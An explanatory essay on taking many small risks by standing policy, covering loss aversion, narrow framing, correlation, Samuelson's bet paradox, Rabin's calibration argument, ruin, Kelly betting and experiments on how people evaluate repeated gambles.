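# Taking many small risks by policy: what independence buys and what a shared cause undoes

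## What is a standing risk policy?

A standing risk policy is a rule that a person or organisation fixes in advance for a class of risky choices and applies each time, instead of judging each risk as it turns up. "Never buy an extended warranty" is one example. The difference matters because many small risks can be much safer together than any one of them looks alone, so long as they do not all go wrong for the same reason. Banks with thousands of loans, regulators of aircraft that share a design, and companies whose AI products all run on one model have to think about this.

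The standard illustration is a story the economist Richard Thaler tells in an interview, Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017). He was teaching a group of executives from a publishing company, each in charge of a magazine or newspaper, with their chief executive in the room. He asked whether they would make an investment with a 50 percent chance of returning 2 million dollars and a 50 percent chance of losing 1 million. Three of the 22 said yes. He then asked the chief executive, who wanted all of them to go ahead.

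The details vary between accounts. Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, a blog post on Thaler's book *Misbehaving*, describes 23 executives, again with three takers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), gives 25 division heads, no dollar amounts and no takers. The point is the same in all three versions, but it rests on an anecdote about a show of hands, not an experiment. The sums below use Kahneman's 25, which makes the arithmetic easiest, and Thaler's stakes.

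### The basic terms

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For one of Thaler's projects, that is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 million dollars. The *standard deviation* measures how far results typically fall from the expected value. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the expected value, again weighted by probability. Both outcomes here lie 1.5 million dollars from the expected value, so a manager with a single project faces a standard deviation of 1.5 million dollars, three times the expected value.

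*Loss aversion* is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Kahneman models it by counting each lost dollar twice. On that scale the project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the manager has no reason to take it. If the same manager takes two such projects with independent outcomes, there is a 25 percent chance of gaining 4 million, a 50 percent chance of gaining 1 million (one success, one failure) and a 25 percent chance of losing 2 million. With losses counted double, the pair is worth 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 million. The manager is as loss-averse as before, but there is less loss to count double, because a success on one project often covers a failure on the other.

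*Narrow framing* means judging each project as if it were the only one, and *broad framing* means treating the whole set as a single choice. The managers framed narrowly and the chief executive broadly, partly because each manager had one project while the chief executive had 25. Together, the 25 projects had an expected gain of 12.5 million and, if they were independent, only about a 5 percent chance of losing money overall. The frame can also extend beyond the firm. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) point out in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* that shareholders typically own stock in many firms, so a risk confined to one firm poses little threat to them.

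That "if" about independence carries a lot of weight. Two projects are *independent* when learning that one has failed tells you nothing about the other. *Correlation*, written ρ, is a number from −1 to 1 for how far two outcomes move together. To compute it, multiply the two outcomes' distances from their expected values, average those products, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. For two of Thaler's projects this boils down to the probability that they end the same way minus the probability that they end differently:

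- Independent projects have ρ = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a 25 percent chance that both fail.
- At ρ = 0.5, the chance that both fail is 37.5 percent.
- At ρ = 1, it is 50 percent, and the two projects amount to one project at double the stakes.

If all 25 projects succeeded or failed together, the chief executive would have an even chance of losing 25 million dollars, though the expected gain would still be 12.5 million.

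Projects can be uncorrelated in every pair and still not be independent as a group. Suppose projects A and B are independent, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, and project C fails exactly when A and B both fail or both succeed. Every pair then has a correlation of zero, but the chance that all three fail is 25 percent, twice what it would be if all three were independent.

### Why the managers said no

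By Thaler's own account, loss aversion may not be the main reason the managers refused, though it is the usual explanation. When he asked one of them why, the manager said, as Outlook Business reports it, that a success might bring a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, while a failure could get him fired. Even someone with no loss aversion would turn that down. The gamble was favourable for the company but not for the manager, so Enterprise Garage blames the chief executive, who had set up the incentives.

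Hindsight makes this worse. In another interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes a chief executive who approves a gamble, watches a competitor bring out a better version of the product, and then remembers never having liked the idea. Thaler recommends writing down beforehand what everyone assumed and agreed. A standing policy can partly serve as that record. If a company has written down that it will take every project of this kind and expects about half to fail, one failure is hardly evidence against the manager who ran it. But a policy of thinking broadly would probably change very little if the company could still fire managers for an unlucky result.

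### Two errors that partly cancel

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads to two errors. People turn down good small risks because they consider each choice apart from future opportunities, and so miss how far many risks taken together would offset one another. They also make overly optimistic forecasts because they rely on their own plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past.

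In the Outlook Business interview, Thaler retells an example of the hopeful forecast from Kahneman's own experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a book about decision-making for teenagers, which they expected to finish in two or three years. He then asked a member who knew of many such projects how long they usually took. The man said that probably half never finish, and that he could not think of a team that had finished in less than seven years. The team had been taking what psychologists call the inside view, which starts from the plan, rather than the outside view, which starts from what happened to similar projects.

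Kahneman observes that optimism keeps loss aversion from paralysing an organisation, while loss aversion keeps the organisation from acting on its most foolish forecasts. Thaler's project, for example, gains 2 million or loses 1 million, so it breaks even on average when its chance of success is one in three. A manager who counts losses double wants a chance of at least one in two. Suppose, for illustration, that optimistic managers overrate every project's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

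| Type of manager | Accepts a project when its true chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts, no loss aversion | 33% |
| Accurate forecasts, loss-averse | 50% |
| Hopeful forecasts, loss-averse | 30% |
| Hopeful forecasts, no loss aversion | 13% |

The manager with both faults, timidity and hopeful forecasting, comes very close to the right answer. If the company cures only the timidity, it starts accepting projects that have, for example, a 20 percent chance of success but that its managers believe have a 40 percent chance. Each of these loses 0.4 million dollars on average. Taking many of them by policy makes an overall loss more likely, just as taking many good projects makes an overall gain more likely. With 25 independent projects of this sort, the company has about a 95 percent chance of losing money overall. Hopeful forecasting is also a *shared cause*, meaning one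 event, component, environment or mistaken assumption that can make several risks go wrong together. If every forecast in the company is 20 points too high, spreading the money over more projects does not reduce the error.

How well the errors cancel depends on their sizes. If forecasts were only 5 points too high, the loss-averse manager would still demand a true chance of 45 percent and pass up many good projects. Forecasts can also be far more than 20 points too high. In a survey that Thaler cites, the median founder of a new business put the chance of success at 90 percent, and a third of founders said 100 percent, while Thaler gives the true figure as 40 to 50 percent. Founders are presumably more hopeful than most people, but the two biases still can't be relied on to cancel. Kahneman says that an organisation able to get rid of both should do so, by combining a risk policy with the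 outside view. The outside view has to come first, or at least at the same time, because a rule for accepting favourable bets depends on accurate estimates of which bets are favourable.

### Rules for everyday risks

Kahneman gives two modest examples of risk policies: always taking the highest deductible (the part of each claim that the policyholder pays) when buying insurance, and never buying extended warranties. Someone who follows these policies will sometimes have to pay for a dented car or a broken washing machine. The policies are supposed to make such losses easier to bear, because the losses are part of a plan that almost certainly saves money over the years.

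Rabin and Bazerman give a sense of how much such a policy saves. Only about 20 percent of extended-warranty premiums goes back to customers in claims, compared with about 40 percent for travel insurance and 10 percent for car-rental insurance. They also argue that a household that keeps buying such cover because it cannot afford surprises may end up more exposed, since the premiums reduce the savings that would have covered the next surprise. They accept that a traveller who would be miserable for a whole holiday without full cover on the rental car may be right to buy it, but they see much less excuse for company leaders to act on such feelings.

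Another reason to have a rule, however many bets there are, is that it keeps decisions consistent. Rabin and Bazerman imagine an executive with two meetings in one morning. In one, she can have a certain profit of 70 million dollars or an even chance of 64 million and 78 million, and she picks the gamble. In the other, she can accept an even chance of gaining 10 million or losing 6 million, and she declines. Her choices leave the firm with either 64 million or 78 million. The opposite choice in both meetings would have left it with either 64 million or 80 million, which has the same worst case and a better best case. A company that applies one attitude to risk everywhere, even a cautious one, avoids this mistake, whereas a company with a bold sales department and a fearful legal department probably makes it all the time.

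### Three conditions

Kahneman sums up the right attitude to small favourable gambles as "you win a few, you lose a few", and he attaches three conditions to it. The gambles must be independent. No possible loss may be large enough to make you worry about your total wealth. And the gambles must not be long shots, each with a very small probability of winning.

His counter-example on independence is a set of investments in a single industry, which would all go bad together. Rabin and Bazerman oppose caution over small risks about as strongly as anyone in this literature, but they make the same exception. They argue that a hundred bets on the same coin flip are one huge bet, and that an insurer covering many homes against earthquakes in one place is right to pass on some of the risk. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* tells managers that a company with many projects will almost never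 see all of them fail, but it too exempts projects that are strongly exposed to the same dangers.

The conditions about total wealth and long shots matter just as much, because perfectly independent bets can violate either of them.

Each extra project makes the policy more dangerous when a single loss could wipe out a company's total wealth. If each project is very profitable on average but carries a 1 in 100 chance of bankrupting the company, then a company that takes 25 independent projects has a 22 percent chance of going bankrupt, and one that takes 100 has a 63 percent chance. Later gains cannot make up for the loss, because a bankrupt company cannot place later bets. This is why Rabin and Bazerman, who object to warranties, still approve of liability insurance for drivers. Thaler's managers faced a similar problem. The company could presumably survive a loss of 1 million dollars, but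 each manager had only one bet and was risking his job on it.

A long-shot project might pay 150 million dollars with a probability of 1 in 100 and otherwise lose 1 million. Its expected value is 0.51 million, almost the same as that of Thaler's project. But 25 independent projects like this have a 78 percent chance of producing no winner, in which case the company loses 25 million. Even 300 of them leave about a 20 percent chance of an overall loss. The policy might suit an investor who can afford thousands of such bets, but the chief executive with 25 divisions should turn it down, or at least not expect the number of divisions to make it safe.

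## When do many small independent risks make a good bet?

If k of Thaler's 25 projects gain 2 million dollars each and the others lose 1 million each, the company's total is 2k − (25 − k) = 3k − 25 million dollars, so it loses money only if 8 or fewer succeed. If the projects are independent, the number of successes behaves like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 33,554,432 possible sequences of tosses, 1,807,781 have 8 heads or fewer, so the chance of an overall loss is 5.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single project.

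The chance falls because the expected gain grows faster than the standard deviation. The expected gain of n projects is 0.5n million dollars. The variances of independent risks, which are the squares of their standard deviations, add up. Each project has a variance of 1.5² = 2.25, so n projects have a total variance of 2.25n and a standard deviation of 1.5√n million dollars. Going from 25 projects to 100 quadruples the expected gain but only doubles the standard deviation.

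| Independent projects | Expected gain (millions) | Standard deviation (millions) | Chance of an overall loss | Largest possible loss (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 31% | 4 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5.4% | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 | 0.04% | 100 |

The number of projects a company needs depends on the ratio of one project's standard deviation to its expected gain. As a rule of thumb, the probability of an overall loss is about 2 percent when the expected total is twice its standard deviation, which takes 4 × ratio² projects. Thaler's project has a ratio of 3, so 36 are enough. The earlier long shot, which has a 1 in 100 chance of paying 150 million dollars, has a ratio of about 29, so a company would need roughly 3,500 of them.

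### Samuelson's colleague

The largest possible loss grows with every added project, even as it becomes less likely. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people who see safety in numbers forget this. He had offered some lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100, which is Thaler's project at one ten-thousandth of the scale. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. He thought the law of averages would then make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

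He was right to be virtually sure. The 100 bets have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars. The economist Matthew Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, puts the chance of losing any money at 1 in 2,300 and the chance of losing more than 1,000 dollars at 1 in 62,000. The worst case, losing all 100 bets, would cost 10,000 dollars and has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

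Samuelson replied that a high probability of winning does not make a bet good. Someone who always picks the option more likely to leave him better off would have to accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of winning a million dollars and a 49 percent chance of losing a million, and few people would do that.

His preferences could also form a cycle. To put numbers on Samuelson's example, suppose gamble X has a 51 percent chance of gaining 1 dollar and a 49 percent chance of losing 100, while gamble Z has a 51 percent chance of losing 1 dollar and a 49 percent chance of gaining 100. He prefers X to not gambling because X will probably bring a gain, and not gambling to Z because Z will probably bring a loss. But he prefers Z to X because Z gives the better result 74 percent of the time.

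Samuelson and his colleague both accepted a different standard, *expected utility*. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and someone who maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, a large loss counts for more than its size in dollars, so even a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money might matter.

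### Working back from the last bet

Samuelson proved a theorem about this. If someone maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could bring him to, he must refuse the whole series too. The proof is easiest to follow from the last bet:

1. After 99 bets, the colleague is somewhere between 9,900 dollars poorer and 19,800 dollars richer than when he started. By the premise, he would refuse one more bet at every one of those levels. The earlier results don't change the odds of the last toss, because the tosses are independent.
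2. Adding the 100th bet therefore lowers his expected utility whatever happened in the first 99. If it lowers expected utility in every case, it also lowers the average over all the cases, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99.
3. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none. So 100 bets are worse than none.

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, has good reason to start the argument from the last toss. Samuelson's own sketch began by ruling out the first toss, but Stefánsson cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's objection that someone who knows more bets are coming may have reason to accept the first one. That objection doesn't apply to the last toss, because no more bets follow it.

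One utility function that can meet the premise is U = −e^(−aw), where w is wealth and a measures how cautious the person is. With this function, each of Samuelson's bets multiplies expected utility by the same factor, ½e^(−200a) + ½e^(100a), however rich the person is. Because this utility is negative, the bet is bad if the factor is above 1 and good if it is below 1. The factor is above 1 when e^(100a) is more than about 1.618, which means that an extra dollar loses more than about 38 percent of its value with every further 100 dollars of wealth. Taking 100 bets applies the same factor 100 times, so anyone with this utility function who refuses one bet would also refuse 100.

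### At every level of wealth?

The premise assumes much more than the colleague said. He only said that he would refuse the bet that day at lunch, and he might have accepted it if he were 15,000 dollars richer. Samuelson conceded in a footnote that a long sequence of bets might be worth taking if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes were not infinitely painful.

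Loss aversion can easily make the premise false. Suppose the colleague counts each lost dollar 2.1 times, measured from his wealth at lunch. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 210 = −5, so he refuses it. But if he were 200 dollars up, he would take another bet, which would leave him either 400 or 100 up. If he were 100 dollars down, he would take it too, because a win would put him ahead. He refuses the bet only around the wealth he started with, so Samuelson's theorem does not apply to him, and he can consistently refuse one bet and want a hundred.

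The economist Stephen Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". The mathematician Ola Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, reports Ross's finding that only two kinds of utility function lead people to reject the same gambles at every level of wealth. One is the exponential function above, and the other is that of someone who is indifferent to risk and so never refuses a favourable bet.

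Hammarlid compares two rates. As the number of bets grows, the probability of a large total loss shrinks exponentially, while the pain of such a loss grows. If the probability shrinks faster than the pain grows, the person accepts once there are enough bets. For Samuelson's bet, his condition is that the pain grows by a factor of less than 1.618 with each further 100 dollars lost, the same threshold as in the exponential case. Anyone who meets this condition and still values some gain will accept a long enough series.

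The economist Karl Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers people who become more willing to take a bet of a given size as they get richer, which is the standard assumption in economics. He finds that they need more wealth to accept several bets than to accept one, whereas Samuelson's footnote suggests that they might accept the series. For example, if utility is −1/wealth, a person needs 401 dollars to accept one of Samuelson's bets, 435 to accept two and 1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with 420 dollars would take one bet but not two, because two losses would leave her with only 220.

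Ross and Whelan differ mainly in how much they let a person lose. Ross allows wealth to fall far below zero, but the result requires a limit on how fast the pain of losses grows. Whelan excludes any series of bets that could take all of a person's wealth, and in most of his examples utility falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. Shareholders who can lose only what they invested in one company are probably closer to Ross's case, and a family that could lose its home is closer to Whelan's. In both cases, judging whether the bets are worth taking requires knowing how bad the worst outcomes are, as well as how many bets there are.

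The option to stop also makes a series of bets more attractive. Samuelson's colleague had to commit to all 100 tosses. Whelan cites a result by the economist Christian Gollier that people with the same standard preferences will accept a bet they would refuse on its own if it is part of a series they can leave. The more rounds remain, the less wealth they need to have before they will accept. A company that can drop a policy after a run of losses has this option, so the policy is worth more to it than the same bets as a fixed package.

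### Rabin's case against refusing the single bet

Rabin thinks the mistake is refusing the single bet. Under expected utility theory, someone would refuse it only because extra money is worth less to her the more she has, and for that to explain her refusal, the value of money would have to fall absurdly fast.

Suppose someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. The next 110 dollars are then worth no more to her than the last 100, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. Since the value of a dollar never rises as she gets richer, it must fall by at least one eleventh over every 210 dollars of wealth. All the dollars she could ever win are therefore worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 dollars at today's value. So she would turn down an even chance of losing 2,310 dollars or gaining any sum, however large. Rabin's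 more exact calculation lowers the 2,310 to 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to Samuelson's colleague. If he met the premise of the theorem, he would also refuse an even chance of losing 200 dollars or gaining 20,000. Rabin remarks that "even a lousy lawyer" could have him declared insane for that. The colleague would also have to value a dollar about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much when 10,000 dollars poorer. (The exponential utility function gives the same number, because it is 1.618 multiplied by itself 100 times.)

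Samuelson suspected that people were wrong to treat tiny probabilities as zero. Rabin answers that when the stakes are this limited, chances of 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 62,000 are plainly negligible.

Whelan disagrees with Ross about long series, but his figures support Rabin on this point. He measures caution on a scale where several empirical studies put people near 1. Someone with 10,001 dollars would need a score above 48 to refuse the single bet, but only above 8.5 to refuse the hundred. Anyone with that much money who refused the single bet would therefore refuse the hundred too, so Whelan's model can't explain why the colleague refused one bet but wanted a hundred. Whelan concludes that the colleague was either joking or not maximising expected utility, and that loss aversion is the most likely explanation.

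Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises a defence of expected utility theory against Rabin. The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj hold that the absurd results follow only if utility depends on a person's total wealth, and not if it depends on income. Defining utility over income avoids Rabin's result, but it lets people value the outcome of a choice separately from everything else they own, which is close to the narrow framing that a standing risk policy is supposed to correct.

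If Rabin is right, people who maximise expected utility of wealth hardly need a policy for small favourable bets, because they would accept nearly all of them one at a time. A policy helps people who turn such bets down because of something like loss aversion or fear of being fired.

### Theories beyond expected utility

Others would give up expected utility theory instead and let the colleague keep both of his answers. *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles* (Chew and Epstein, 1988) showed that under more general theories of choice, a cautious person may refuse a single gamble at every level of wealth yet accept many independent copies of it, a combination Samuelson ruled out.

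According to Stefánsson, these theories reject the proof's inference that if the 100th bet makes things worse however the first 99 turn out, it must make the whole package worse. The inference is less obvious than it sounds, because "worse" here means worse before the last coin lands. If the last toss wins, the colleague is glad to have the extra bet.

He illustrates the point with a lottery of 100 tickets. Option A pays 3,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays 2,400 dollars on tickets 1 to 34. Neither pays anything on the rest. A cautious person who learned that the winning number was between 1 and 34 might choose B, which would then guarantee her 2,400 dollars. If she learned that the number was above 34, she would not care which she had. But before learning anything, she might reasonably choose A, because she will probably get nothing either way, and A pays 1,100 dollars more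 while lowering her chance of winning by only one percentage point. Anyone who accepts this pattern of choices has to reject the step in Samuelson's proof, so the proof can't show that such a person is irrational.

Alternatives to expected utility theory have problems too. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general theories of this kind, so in some of them modest caution over small bets again implies absurd caution over large ones. Stefánsson also discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's point that these theories may imply that someone should refuse a bet on its own but accept it as one of all the bets she will face in her life. A complete defense of the colleague would have to explain why he should consider the single bet on its own, and Kahneman's advice about small gambles implies that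 he shouldn't.

### Adding risks and dividing them

Samuelson thought his colleague should instead have asked for 100 bets at a hundredth of the size, each to win 2 dollars or lose 1.

| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | 50% | $100 |
| 100 bets, win $200 or lose $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $10,000 |
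| 100 bets, win $2 or lose $1 | $50 | $15 | 0.04% | $100 |

The hundred small bets are better than the single large one for anyone who dislikes risk, because they have the same expected gain and worst case but a tenth of the spread. The hundred full-sized bets have a much larger expected gain, but put 100 times as much money at risk. Samuelson adds that if the bets are small enough, anyone who maximises expected utility will accept favourable odds, because over a very small range each dollar is worth practically the same as the next.

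An insurance company works the same way. If it insures twice as many ships, it doubles its largest possible loss. If it also doubles the number of owners, the largest possible loss per owner stays the same, and a large loss for each owner becomes less likely. The owners can also reduce their risk without insuring more ships, by selling half of their shares to new owners.

This also separates the chief executive from the managers. If the 25 managers had shared the results of all 25 projects equally, each would have had the same expected gain of 0.5 million dollars and the same largest possible loss of 1 million. But the standard deviation for each would have dropped from 1.5 million to 0.3 million, and the chance of a loss from 50 percent to 5.4 percent. A company that takes on more projects with the same capital and owners gets the larger expected gain but not this reduction in risk.

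### Harms that only add up

In all these examples, successes make up for failures. But some activities carry a small chance of a harm that no later success can undo, such as a death. If each repetition independently has probability p of causing the harm, the chance that it never happens in n repetitions is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Times | Chance of at least one harm, if p = 0.1% |
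|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

When the chance of at least one harm over n uses is small, it is close to n × p, where p is the risk of each use. An organisation that wants to keep that chance below 1 percent over 1,000 uses must therefore reduce the risk of each use to about 1 in 100,000. Reviewers who approve each use separately because a 0.1 percent risk is small will overlook the combined risk.

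Large numbers make such harms more predictable. With a million uses, an organisation can expect about 1,000 harms, give or take roughly 32. Predictability is useful if money can make up for the harm, because the organisation can then compare the benefit of each use with the expected loss and set money aside. But it doesn't help the people who are harmed, and the expected number of harms still grows in proportion to the number of uses.

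### Losses that end the series

A run of small losses can also cause ruin. Samuelson gives the example of the casino at Monte Carlo, where the odds favour the house but a run of bad luck could still bankrupt it.

The danger can be calculated for a company that takes Thaler's projects one after another and must close when its capital is gone. Let r be the chance that the company ever falls 1 million dollars below its current capital. Half the time, the next project fails and this happens at once. Otherwise the company gains 2 million and would have to fall by 3 million, which has a probability of r³. So r = ½ + ½r³, which gives r = 0.618. A company with K million dollars has a probability of 0.618 to the power K of ever going bankrupt. That is 62 percent with 1 million, 9 percent with 5 million and 0.8 percent with 10 million.

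More capital reduces these figures, but more good projects do not. Most of the danger comes early, before gains have built up. A company with 5 million dollars has an 8.3 percent chance of going bankrupt during the first 25 projects. If it could borrow freely and finish all 25, its chance of losing 5 million or more overall would be only 0.7 percent. The order of wins and losses doesn't change the total, but a run of losses can bankrupt a company that can't borrow before later wins make up for it.

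### Betting for long-run growth

One way to avoid ruin is to stake a share of current wealth each time instead of a fixed sum. Gains and losses then multiply. Fight Finance, a teaching site, gives an example of Samuelson's in which an investment turns each dollar into 2.70 dollars or 0.30 dollars with equal probability, for an average of 1.50 dollars. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 2.7 × 0.3 = 0.81, so an investor who puts in everything each time typically loses about 10 percent a round. After 100 rounds, the expected value of one dollar is about 4 × 10¹⁷ dollars, while the median result is less than a hundredth of a cent. A few very lucky runs account for nearly all of the average.

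In 1956 John Kelly proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth. In this example, the Kelly investor stakes 42 percent of her wealth each round, and her wealth typically grows by 10 percent a round. Given enough rounds, she will almost surely end up richer than anyone who follows a substantially different rule.

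Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, attacked the belief that the Kelly rule therefore maximises expected utility, or nearly does, over a long series. In a later paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he granted that the Kelly investor will very probably end up richer than him, but he was choosing to suit his own taste for risk, not to maximise his chance of ending up richest. His colleague had made the same mistake of looking only at the probability of coming out ahead. In the example, someone whose utility is −1/wealth should stake 20 percent a round, whether there is one round or a thousand.

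Samuelson seems right that the Kelly rule is not best for everyone. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, the economist William Ziemba (2016) defends the rule because it gives the highest median wealth and reaches large goals fastest, but he counts the extremely large bets it can call for among its faults. The long run may also be too long to matter. According to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, it can be "quite long" in risky situations, which include many business ventures.

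The growth calculation is still a useful warning against staking too much. In Samuelson's example, anyone who stakes more than 84 percent of their wealth each round will almost surely end up with next to nothing if they continue long enough, even though every round is favourable on average.

### Losses too uneven to average out

Averaging also works badly when a few enormous losses make up most of the total. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α for large x. If α is above 2, the typical error in the average loss shrinks with the square root of the number of risks, so 100 times as many risks cut the error to a tenth. If α is 1.5, the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many risks. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite and the average never settles on a fixed value, however many risks there are.

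The St. Petersburg game, which Samuelson also discusses, is a case with α equal to 1. A player tosses a coin until the first head and receives 1 dollar if it comes on the first toss, 2 dollars if it comes on the second, 4 on the third and so on. More customers make the game worse for the seller, because the typical payout per customer keeps rising with their number. It is roughly 5 dollars with 1,000 customers and roughly 10 with a million, so any fixed price eventually becomes too low as customers are added.

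Hammarlid's main result for independent bets doesn't cover very uneven losses, because it applies only when the chance of a large total loss falls exponentially as the number of bets grows. When losses are very uneven, a huge total usually comes from one huge loss, so the chance of a huge total from n bets is about n times the chance of a huge loss on a single bet.

A ceiling on each loss makes averaging work again, but it may take a very large number of risks. If the seller of the St. Petersburg game limits each payout to 1,048,576 dollars, the expected payout falls to 11 dollars. At a price of 12 dollars, the seller makes an average profit of 1 dollar per customer, with a standard deviation of about 1,250 dollars. The seller would need about 6 million customers by the same rule of thumb that gave 36 for Thaler's projects.

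## Do people and organisations choose better when they see many risks together?

Accepting more risk is not the same as choosing better, so the clearest evidence comes from choices where one answer is worse whatever a person's attitude to risk. Rabin and Bazerman describe a test of this kind from 1986 by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky. Participants saw two decisions on one sheet of paper:

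- a sure gain of 240 dollars, or a 25 percent chance of gaining 1,000
- a sure loss of 750 dollars, or a 75 percent chance of losing 1,000

In the first decision, 84 percent took the sure gain. In the second, 87 percent took the gamble. Together those choices give a 75 percent chance of losing 760 dollars and a 25 percent chance of gaining 240. The two rejected options together give a 75 percent chance of losing 750 and a 25 percent chance of gaining 250, which is 10 dollars better either way, but only 3 percent picked that pair. Rabin and the economist Georg Weizsäcker later repeated the test with much smaller stakes. When they also asked people to choose directly between the combined results, nobody picked the worse combination.

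So people choose better when someone adds up the risks for them. Having both decisions on the same page was not enough.

### One bet or many

In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) found that people sometimes reject a single play of a gamble but accept repeated plays. One of their gambles offered an even chance of winning 2,000 dollars or losing 500, and 45 percent of participants said they would play it once. Someone who played it five times would lose money overall only if they lost all five plays, a 1 in 32 chance.

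Redelmeier and Tversky also found that people tended to go back to judging a gamble by itself when it was singled out from a larger set. Physicians, too, chose differently when they considered cases one at a time than when they considered many together. Even people who know that a bet belongs to a series may judge it by itself when it comes up, which is a reason to set a policy in advance.

*The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight studies in which people were more willing to take favourable gambles if they could play them many times. One of the eight, by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi (1999), had less tidy results than that suggests. They offered three groups Samuelson's bet, an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, and Rabin and Bazerman report how many accepted:

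| Group | Would take one bet | Would take 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Evening MBA students | 64% | 75% |
| Coffee shop visitors | 43% | 66% |
| Undergraduates | 77% | 50% |

The undergraduates became more cautious as the offer became safer, and Benartzi and Thaler suspected that this was because they misjudged the odds. To test this, they offered undergraduates 150 plays of a small gamble for real money, with an average total gain of 6 dollars and a 1 in 300 chance of losing anything overall. Only 49 percent accepted. On average, participants thought the chance of an overall loss was 1 in 4. When Benartzi and Thaler showed them a picture of the possible totals and their probabilities, 90 percent accepted.

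Specialists can miscalculate these odds too. Rabin and Bazerman put the chance of losing money on Samuelson's 100 bets at 1 in 700, about three times the correct figure of 1 in 2,300.

A graph of the distribution of the total also makes people less willing to accept repeated gambles that lose money on average, so it does more than encourage risk-taking. A diagram that shows only the number of plays does not have this effect. An organisation that wants its staff to think broadly should therefore probably show them the distribution of the total rather than just remind them that there will be other projects.

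Instructions can also help. In 2009, the psychologist Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues had people make a long series of choices, sometimes treating each as the only one and sometimes "thinking like a trader" with a whole portfolio. Participants were less loss-averse when they thought like traders. Those whose loss aversion fell also had a weaker physical reaction to losses, measured by how much they sweated. But an experimenter told them how to think, and managers deciding alone usually get no such instruction.

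All these acceptance rates depend heavily on wording. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, compare the 45 percent who would play Redelmeier and Tversky's gamble once with the 78 percent who took the same single gamble when another experiment offered it as a choice between "$0 with certainty" and the risky option. In Ert and Erev's own experiment, students could win or lose 10 Israeli shekels (about $2.70) with equal probability. Asked whether they wanted to play, 53 percent said yes when the stake was described as 10 shekels, but only 32 percent when it was described as 1,000 agoras, the same amount. A change in acceptance of 10 or 20 percentage points is therefore weak evidence about people's underlying attitude to risk.

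### Looking at results less often

A policy can also change how often people check whether they are winning. Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, tested whether this affects how much people bet, using a game that many researchers have since copied. Participants received new money in each of nine rounds and decided how much of it to bet. Each bet had a one-third chance of gaining 250 percent and a two-thirds chance of losing the whole stake, for an average gain of about 17 percent. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other group fixed its bet for three rounds at a time and then saw the three results together. The group that saw results every round bet less.

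The usual explanation is *myopic loss aversion*, meaning that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and look only a short way ahead. A single bet loses money 67 percent of the time, but three equal bets together lose money only 30 percent of the time. Someone who gives a lost dollar 1.5 times the weight of a gained one values a one-dollar bet at ⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × 1.5 = −0.17 dollars and refuses it, but values three such bets together at +0.06 dollars and accepts them.

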